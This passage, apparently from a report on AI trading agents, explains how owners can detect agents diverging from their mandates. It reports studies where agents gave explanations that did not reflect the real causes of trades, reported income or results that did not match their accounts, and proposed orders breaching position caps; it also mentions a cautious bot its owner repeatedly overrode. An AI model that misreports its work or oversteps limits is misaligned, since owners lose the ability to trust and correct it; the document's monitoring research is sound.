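Revising a mandate can fix problems that repeating it can't, because a revision can add something the principal left out or has only just learned. But its effect doesn't always last. Nesler had to override his cautious bot repeatedly, which suggests that correcting one trade may not change the next. A revision can also make a good mandate worse if it reflects a passing mood.

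*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2022) models the trade-off in how often a robo-adviser contacts its client. The adviser chooses her portfolio according to her risk aversion, which changes with her circumstances, the market and the economy, but it learns of these changes only when they are in contact. If contact is rare, the adviser works with outdated information, while if it is frequent, the information is newer but the client's answers depend more on the latest returns. She overstates her risk aversion after a bad month and understates it after a good one. When there is more time between contacts, good and bad months partly cancel out, so returns distort her answers less.

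A much simpler calculation shows how this leads to a best interval. Suppose the client's true γ changes by about 6% in a typical month, and the mood after a single month's returns shifts her reported γ by about 21%. If her mood depends on the average return since the last contact, and contacts are m months apart, the typical squared error is about

0.06² × m/2 + 0.21²/m

The first term is the average error from outdated information, and the second is the error from mood.

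| Time between contacts | Typical error in γ |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% |
| 5 months | 13% |
| 12 months | 16% |
| 24 months | 21% |

The error is smallest when the interval is about five months. If the client's moods were twice as strong, the best interval would be about ten months. Real clients differ, and nobody can determine these two numbers from an account, so the calculation doesn't give the right schedule for a particular person.

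Capponi and colleagues also argue that the portfolio's Sharpe ratio and distribution of returns improve if the adviser resists the client's tendency to cut her market exposure in recessions. That may suit a client with a secure income, but recessions also make job losses more likely, so a client who wants less risk may be judging her situation correctly. An adviser that treats her request as a bias could override a real need.

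In the model, the adviser and client communicate at planned times. A customer can message her trading agent at any hour, and is probably most likely to do so after a large loss, when her mood most affects what she writes. It makes sense to leave questions about her attitude to risk until a planned review, but a new fact, such as a date for buying a house, should reach the agent immediately.

### A panic instruction after a fall

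Suppose a principal has $30,000 in shares and $20,000 in the safe asset, which for simplicity pays no interest. The money is for a pension in thirty years. Shares fall by 30%, which reduces the account to $41,000. She tells the agent, "Sell everything until this is over," and within a minute it sells the shares for $21,000. Shares then rise by 25%, she feels calmer, and the agent buys back with the $21,000.

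| | Keeps her shares | Sells and buys back |
|---|---|---|
| After the fall | $41,000 | $41,000 |
| After shares rise by 25% | $46,250 | $41,000 |
| When shares return to their original price | $50,000 | $44,000 |

The instruction cost her $6,000, though the agent carried it out perfectly. But if shares had fallen by another 25% after the sale, selling would have left her with $41,000 instead of $35,750, so one outcome can't show whether it was a mistake. Under the earlier assumptions about returns, a year out of the market costs her an average of $1,050 (5% of $21,000). In exchange, she reduces a risk that someone with thirty years to wait can usually bear.

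Another principal might have the same account but need $40,000 in a year. After the fall, she has only $1,000 to spare. If she keeps her shares, she has about a 16% chance of falling short. If she sells and earns 4% on the safe asset, she will have $42,640. She might write the same sentence in the same mood, and for her it would be the right instruction. The agent can distinguish the two cases only if it knows when each principal needs the money.

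The fund research company Morningstar estimates each year how much investors lose through the timing of their purchases and sales. In the 2025 edition of *Mind the Gap*, it found that the average dollar in US funds earned 7.0% a year over the ten years to the end of 2024, while the funds themselves returned 8.2%. On $50,000 invested for ten years, that difference is about $11,600. Panic selling explains only part of the gap. Someone who invests a little from each salary has more money in the fund in later years, so her return can differ from the fund's even if she never reacts to the market. The estimate covers ordinary fund investors, so it doesn't show whether AI agents would widen the gap by making it easier to act on impulse or narrow it by keeping to a plan.

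A principal can decide in a calm moment how her agent should handle such instructions. For example, the agent could act at once if she gives a new date or amount, and otherwise ask what has changed, wait a day and ask for confirmation. At the volatility assumed here, $21,000 in shares typically moves by about $240 in a day, in either direction, although the figure could be several times higher in a crash. That risk is small compared with a $6,000 mistake. The delay should apply only to accounts that can withstand it, because an exchange might liquidate a highly leveraged position within the day.

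## How divergence can be detected

Most people judge an agent by their account balance. A sudden large loss shows up there immediately, but a steady loss from pursuing the wrong objective can go unnoticed for decades.

### Why the balance is a poor alarm

Suppose an agent's decisions cost the account 2% a year compared with a suitable index fund. The gap between the account and the fund also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10% a year. After T years, the average yearly gap has a standard error of 10%/√T. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant at about two standard errors, which the shortfall reaches when

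2% = 2 × 10%/√T

so √T = 10 and T = 100 years. Even after a century, the principal would have only an even chance of a significant result, because luck makes the measured gap smaller than the true one half the time. For an 80% chance she would need about 200 years. If the fund earns 7% a year and the agent 5%, $50,000 grows to about $216,000 in thirty years instead of $381,000, so she could lose $165,000 long before the evidence was in.

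Checking the balance every day doesn't reveal a shortfall sooner, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last balance. Larger shortfalls show up sooner. With the same noise, a 10% annual shortfall takes four years to reach two standard errors, and a 40% shortfall takes three months.

Changes in risk show up quickly in an account's balance. The standard error of a volatility estimate from n daily returns is roughly the volatility divided by √(2n). With three months of daily returns (about 63), that is about 9% of the volatility, so an agent that doubles an account's volatility from 7% to 14% can soon be detected. Daily returns don't reveal the risk taken by an agent that sells crash insurance, because they vary little until a crash happens.

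### Market exposure and skill

Much of the noise in an account's balance comes from the market, and a principal can remove some of it by estimating what the account's market exposure alone would have earned and subtracting that. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) did this for 91 simulated runs of six models. The agents traded 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. Each agent started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth trading day, and could not borrow or bet on falling prices. For each decision, it saw only headlines that had already been published.

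Wang then fitted an equation to each run's daily returns:

account return − safe return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The first factor is the return of an S&P 500 fund above the safe rate. The others are the extra returns of small companies, the Nasdaq 100, and shares that had recently done well. The b values measure how strongly the account moves with each factor, and b₁ is usually called beta. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, which may reflect skill. An account that keeps half its money in the index and half in the safe asset has a beta of 0.5. In 2022, when the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, such an account would have lost about half as much, even if the agent managing it had no skill.

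All six models lost less than the fund in 2022, mostly because they held fewer shares. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. No run in any period had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after removing this exposure, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Removing the exposure reduces the noise, but not enough for alpha to reveal a problem quickly. The typical standard error after about a year was 7.2%, so an agent with a true alpha of −2% a year would need about 52 years to reach two standard errors.

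Individual trades provide more observations. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill should rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. The agents showed little or no skill in choosing companies, but that doesn't mean their objectives were wrong. Beta is often more useful to a principal, because it indicates whether a good year came from more risk than she wanted.

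In another experiment, Wang added rules to the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna, which traded nine stocks and index funds. Wang tested each rule in six pairs of runs, with the rule included in only one run of each pair. The table gives the average change in percentage points, with 95% uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Rule in the prompt | Share of account in stocks | Total return | Part of the return change due to which stocks it held |
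|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 30% in cash when market signals are poor or unclear | −30.3 (−36.2 to −24.6) | −5.6 (−19.4 to +4.5) | −1.1 |
| Always keep 30% in cash | −36.7 (−43.6 to −29.3) | −4.2 (−18.7 to +7.6) | −1.5 |
| Sell a stock that falls 8% | −10.4 (−12.4 to −7.9) | −4.9 (−16.1 to +6.3) | −5.8 |
| At most 25% in one stock | −7.6 (−14.6 to −1.1) | −8.1 (−20.0 to 0.0) | −5.2 |

Wang concludes that rules changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. The last two rows don't fully support this, because there the choice of stocks accounts for more than five points of lost return. A safer conclusion is that no rule improved the choice of stocks. Six pairs were too few to establish any effect on returns, but the first two rules lowered the share invested in stocks in every pair. A principal who wants to know whether an agent follows an instruction should therefore check its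 holdings before its profits.

### Comparing holdings with limits

The simplest check on behaviour compares the account with the numbers in the mandate. If the mandate requires at least half the account in the safe asset and the agent holds 36%, a single comparison reveals the breach. The check works only if the mandate contains a number and the account data are correct and recent. A check run only at the close misses any breach that the agent corrects earlier in the day.

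A limit can also apply to the wrong unit, such as each stock rather than each company. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, tested models in TradeArena, a simulated trading system that records each plan, risk check and order. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 chose among 51 US stocks every hour, with a cap of 8% on each. Several times it proposed putting a combined 160% of the account into GOOGL and GOOG, two classes of shares in Google's parent company. Their hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994. The software cut the pair to less than 11%, but a cap of 8% per stock would let an agent put 16% of the account into one company by holding 8% in each class.

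An owner also can't tell from the holdings what the agent tried to do. In a separate TradeArena test with 52 weekly decisions, the software reduced or blocked at least one order in 28 to 41 of the weeks, depending on the model. An owner who saw only the final holdings would have thought these agents were cautious. Xue therefore measured the gap between the portfolio each agent proposed and the one the software allowed. A growing gap suggests that the agent depends more and more on the software's limits.

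### Working out γ from holdings

Merton's rule can also be solved for γ, which gives the risk aversion that an account's holdings imply:

γ = (μ − r) / (wσ²)

With the earlier assumptions (stocks return 5 points more than the safe asset, with 18% volatility), an all-stock account implies a γ of 0.05/0.0324, or about 1.5. If the client's γ is 4, she should have about 39% in stocks, so the agent is taking about 2.6 times the risk she would choose. Unlike a check against a cash target, this comparison works even if the mandate doesn't include a percentage.

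The calculation can't show whether an agent chose stocks because it tolerates risk or because it is optimistic about returns. An agent with a γ of 4 would also put everything in stocks if it expected them to beat the safe asset by 13 percentage points a year. The principal would want to correct either problem, but reminding the agent of her risk aversion wouldn't fix a bad forecast.

The implied γ also changes with market conditions. On average, Wang's agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February 2020 and 14% at its low on 23 March. Under fixed assumptions, the implied γ rose from 2.2 to 11 in about a month. But if the agents had raised their volatility forecast from 18% to 40%, their γ didn't change, and an alarm based on fixed assumptions would still have gone off.

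The account may also be only part of her wealth. An $8,000 account entirely in stocks suits a γ of 4 if she has another $12,700 in savings. Even then, γ does not reflect when she needs the money.

### Testing for a stable preference

Even without knowing γ, a principal can check whether the agent's choices fit any stable preference. Suppose one contract pays $1 if the market rises over the year and another pays $1 if it falls. The agent has $100 to spend on each of two days.

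| | Price of "rise" | Price of "fall" | What the agent buys for $100 | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 cents | 40 cents | 150 "rise", 25 "fall" | $75 |
| Tuesday | 40 cents | 60 cents | 25 "rise", 150 "fall" | $75 |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the agent could have bought the other day's contracts and had $25 left over, but it chose not to. An agent with a stable preference for more money would not make both choices, whatever its attitude to risk.

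This reasoning holds only if the agent's view of the odds stayed the same. If bad news came out overnight, both purchases may have been sensible. The test also can't detect an agent that is consistently wrong, such as one that borrows as much as it can every day.

Evidence from trading agents is mostly indirect. In the stock-market simulation by Li and colleagues, agents switched trading styles in ways that only partly matched theories of investor behaviour, but this mismatch doesn't prove that their preferences are unstable. Barton and colleagues replayed each recorded situation three times and didn't let the model stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or direction of its trade in 35% of situations, while two Qwen3.7 models did so in roughly 90–95%.

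Barton and colleagues point out that several trades can satisfy a loosely worded strategy, and that the changes had no measurable cost. An agent that picks at random between equally good trades isn't necessarily drifting. A single decision reveals little about such an agent's preferences, so a useful test needs many repetitions.

### Replaying a decision with one instruction changed

An operator can find out whether an instruction affects an agent by storing everything the model received at one decision, changing one sentence, and running both versions many times. DXRG used this method to tune its prompts before the launch of DX Terminal Pro. A provider could use it to test whether an agent accounts for a house deposit by adding "I need $40,000 next September" to the mandate and checking whether the agent buys fewer shares.

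The number of runs matters. Suppose an agent sells in 10% of replays under the old instruction and 20% under the new one. With 100 replays of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 5 percentage points

so the difference is just two standard errors. Two hundred model calls can thus reveal a change in behaviour that might take years to appear in the balance.

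A replay needs the complete original input and the same model version. It measures only the immediate effect, so it misses problems that build up as the account and the memory change. It also can't show that the new behaviour is better for the principal. If no one thinks to add the sentence about the house, the replay won't reveal that it is missing.

### Comparing identical agents first

Comparing two versions of an agent requires measuring how much identical agents differ by luck. When Barton and colleagues compared groups of agents with the same prompt template, profits differed by about $3,500 between groups. They now treat any smaller difference as noise. Timing alone can have a large effect. In three pairs of setups that were identical except for a 15-minute difference in schedule, the results were −$88 versus +$21, +$17 versus −$38, and +$9 versus −$75.

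Wang found similar variation over longer periods. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models differed by only 8.7 points, so one run of each is not enough to rank most of them.

Several other rules that Barton and colleagues follow in their research are relevant to monitoring. They treat a day, rather than a trade, as the basic observation, because all trades on one day share the same market. Treating trades as independent made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. They look at choices before profits, because a preference for certain assets can show up within a day, but its effect on profits takes weeks to appear.

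They also warn against checking repeatedly until something looks significant. One of their p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so the conclusion depended on when they looked. Testing for many definitions of a fault creates the same problem. If an agent has no fault and an auditor runs 35 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. The auditor should choose the test in advance or report all 35 results.

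### Records from instruction to settlement

When an agent does something unexpected, the owner needs to know whether the cause was her instruction, the prompt, the model or the software that placed the order. DX Terminal Pro kept evidence for each. According to Barton and colleagues, every log entry linked the full prompt, the model's answer and written reasoning, the requested trade, the result of the software's checks, the holdings and the final transaction. The owners' settings and strategies were on the blockchain, so DXRG couldn't quietly change the record of what an owner had asked for.

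Such a record must use the version of the instruction that applied at the time. For example, one agent in DXRG's second fleet kept trading under a deleted strategy, and an auditor who looked only at its current settings would have found no explanation. An auditor also has to check whether actions reported as successful actually succeeded. In one of DXRG's tests, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection had reported that they went through.

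*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of record to audit 13 models, which made three decisions a day from March to June 2026 in a simulation of ten stocks on Shanghai's STAR Market. The researchers compared each agent's report with its order, the simulator's response and the change in its account. They also checked whether the agent's reasons matched the material it had, whether it had overlooked important facts, and whether it described its own finances correctly. Two of the researchers judged the reasons independently, and outside practitioners helped settle disagreements.

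Researchers reviewed 1,070 occasions when an agent traded and found at least one gap in 73% of them. A gap could be an error or something that couldn't be verified because the records were incomplete. Most gaps concerned evidence, such as when an agent cited a company's rising revenue but ignored large losses in the same document. Qwen3 235B always submitted a valid report, but on 25% of occasions the report did not match what had happened in the account. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, and at least one gap on 68% of occasions.

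An agent can overlook a fact and still buy something suitable, so the 73% doesn't measure how many trades went against the mandate. When the researchers recalculated returns without the flagged trades, removing those with evidence gaps raised returns by an average of 8.9 points. But it also changed how much each account held in stocks, so the gain alone doesn't prove that bad reasoning caused the losses.

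### Audit tests for rules

A trade log can also show whether an agent follows its own rules. Naja and colleagues ran five tests of this on their company's four agents and published the trade data so others could repeat the tests.

| Test | Condition for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losses stay within the declared stop | At least 95% of total losses inside the stop; 95th-percentile loss at most 1.25 times the stop | Pass: 95.7–99.6% inside; 1.02–1.14 times |
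| Stops stay steady when volatility changes | Typical stop in volatile markets within 10% of that in calm ones | Partial: unchanged for three agents; one tightened from 5.0% to 3.9% |
| Stops don't widen after losses | Typical stop no wider after one or two losses than after a win | Pass for all four |
| Trading doesn't increase after losses | Share of trades that follow a loss within 2 points of the share of trades that lose | Pass: within 0.3 points |
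| No more than five positions open | No breach in any run | Partial: 23 of 24 runs |

The third and fourth tests are weaker than they appear. The third checks the stop but not the size of the position. An agent that puts $5,000 into a trade with a 1% stop risks $50. If it loses and then puts in $10,000 with the same stop, it doubles its risk to $100 and still passes the third test.

An agent that holds one position at a time would pass the fourth test almost automatically, because exactly one trade follows each loss, however quickly it comes. It would pass even if it traded again within a minute of every loss but waited a day after every win. The agents in question could hold several positions at once, so the test could detect some changes, but the time between trades would be a better measure.

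Naja and colleagues also tested whether a few lucky assets explained the results. Each agent got 40–48% of its gains from one asset, but that asset was different for each agent. The ranking of the agents stayed the same when the researchers gave each the same mix of assets. One agent's small profit disappeared without either Dogecoin or Solana. The log shows that this agent's own exit rules closed 323 trades at an average return of −0.002%. The other 26 trades, most of which closed during the August outage that disabled automatic exits, averaged +0.40%. The agent's profit therefore came entirely from trades that its rules didn't close.

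An auditor can test an audit by planting faults. Wang put 48 leaks of future information into recorded runs to see whether a checking program would find them. The program missed 12 when its checks were on fixed dates, because in 2026 those dates fell between the agents' weekly decisions. It caught all 48 when Wang moved the checks to decision days. A broker could similarly plant a forbidden order in a test account to confirm that its alarm works.

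### Whether to trust an agent's explanations

An agent's explanation is the easiest evidence for a principal to read, but it may not give the real cause of a trade. A tester can check this by changing the company names, keeping the prices and other market data the same, and comparing the agent's choices and explanations before and after. If the choices change with the names but the explanations cite only market data, the explanations leave out a cause.

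There is some evidence that company names influence models. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites studies by Glasserman and Lin (2023) and Nakagawa and colleagues (2024), which found that these names can bias a model's reading of financial news, and describes this as one of several biases in models' investment judgements. In Wang's experiment, agents that saw the real names and dates had a beta 0.21 higher on average than agents that saw aliases, and their beta was higher in 38 of 43 pairs. But Wang changed names and dates together, and measured the effect on trades without checking whether the agents' explanations mentioned it. The result therefore supports only the first half of the ticker-name test.

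Wang's experiments with news allow a closer comparison of agents' stated reasons with the causes of their decisions. The agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but they earned about as much with no headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, as they did with the correct ones. Their explanations could still be true, since an agent can act on news that doesn't raise its earnings. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy companies with positive news.

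The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had a recent bad headline, and 31.2% of such holdings when Wang hid the headlines. Prices alone apparently led to about as many sales, so an agent that gives a headline as its reason for selling would often have sold without seeing it.

Explanations can also misstate facts about the account. Some of DXRG's agents reported income from funding payments, which traders on such exchanges pay each other, although the simulation never made any. Barton and colleagues therefore use completed trades, rather than agents' descriptions of them, to decide whether a change has worked. Explanations can still suggest what to test. If an agent says it sold because the principal needed cash, she can check whether her mandate mentions this need and, if it does, replay the decision without that sentence to see whether the agent still sells.

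### Warnings before a loss

All these checks look at what an agent has already done. Xue looked for signs in agents' written plans that a large loss, or drawdown, was coming. The method turns each plan into a list of numbers, so that plans with similar wording get similar lists. Some versions add market and risk data. Xue compared the four decisions before each drawdown with decisions in normal periods, and measured how varied the plans were. Across 80 drawdowns in eight model runs, the plans moved away from their normal pattern and became less varied before the drawdown.

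The signal came from the models' holdings as well as their wording. When models had to give target holdings without explanation, the narrowing in their language disappeared, but the holdings were still informative. The pattern also remained when Xue added random errors to the market data.

These changes in the plans may not be an early warning. Xue describes them as coming before the low point of a drawdown, but by then the account may already have been falling for weeks, and the plans may simply have reflected those losses. The ten drawdowns in each run are also unlikely to be independent, and a researcher can identify the four decisions before a low point only once it has passed. A better test would define the alarm in advance, apply it to new accounts, and count how often it goes off without a drawdown.

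Barton and colleagues tried to predict liquidations in DXRG's second fleet. They had a small model read the same text as the trading agent and used the small model's internal activity to screen orders. Flagging the riskiest 10% of positions this way caught 71 of the 205 liquidations. A screen based on 25 simpler features, such as numbers from the account and market, caught 57. Flagging 10% at random would have caught about 20.

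The better screen flagged about 640 positions, of which roughly 570 were never liquidated. It added information only after the small model had processed the order itself, so it could stop a dangerous order but not warn of one in advance. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional.

A much simpler rule might do better. Flagging every position that used a momentum strategy at the highest frequency setting, the risky combination described earlier, would have raised slightly more alarms and caught 128 liquidations. The researchers found this pattern in the same data used to count those liquidations, so it may be weaker in new accounts, but any complex screen should have to outperform this rule.

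### When every check passes

The principal who needed $48,000 of her $50,000 in a year had a 12% chance of falling short even when her agent followed her mandate and kept half the account in shares and half in the safe asset. Such an agent could pass every check, because its holdings match the limits and imply a steady γ of about 3, its orders change correctly when a tester changes the percentage, its reports agree with the account, and its explanations are true.

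None of the checks can detect the risk to the owner's money, because they compare the agent only with its mandate, its records or its own earlier choices. The eight checks by Liu and colleagues and the nine tests by Naja and colleagues use no information about what she needs the money for. A more careful audit of the same logs would only confirm that the agent followed the mandate.

The person has to supply the missing evidence. She may have signed a contract for a flat, lost her job or spent the savings she kept elsewhere. With her permission, a provider could watch for some of these changes, such as a salary that stops arriving, but it would need to ask her about a large withdrawal, which might be for a holiday or a hospital bill.

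It may also help to show her what the mandate could lead to. She might approve "half in shares" without much thought, but object to "a 12% chance of having less than $48,000 next September". But the provider must already know the amount and the date to calculate that figure. If it doesn't, it can show her several possible balances for next year and ask what each would force her to change. An answer like "I couldn't buy the flat" would show that the mandate is wrong, even if the agent has followed it exactly.
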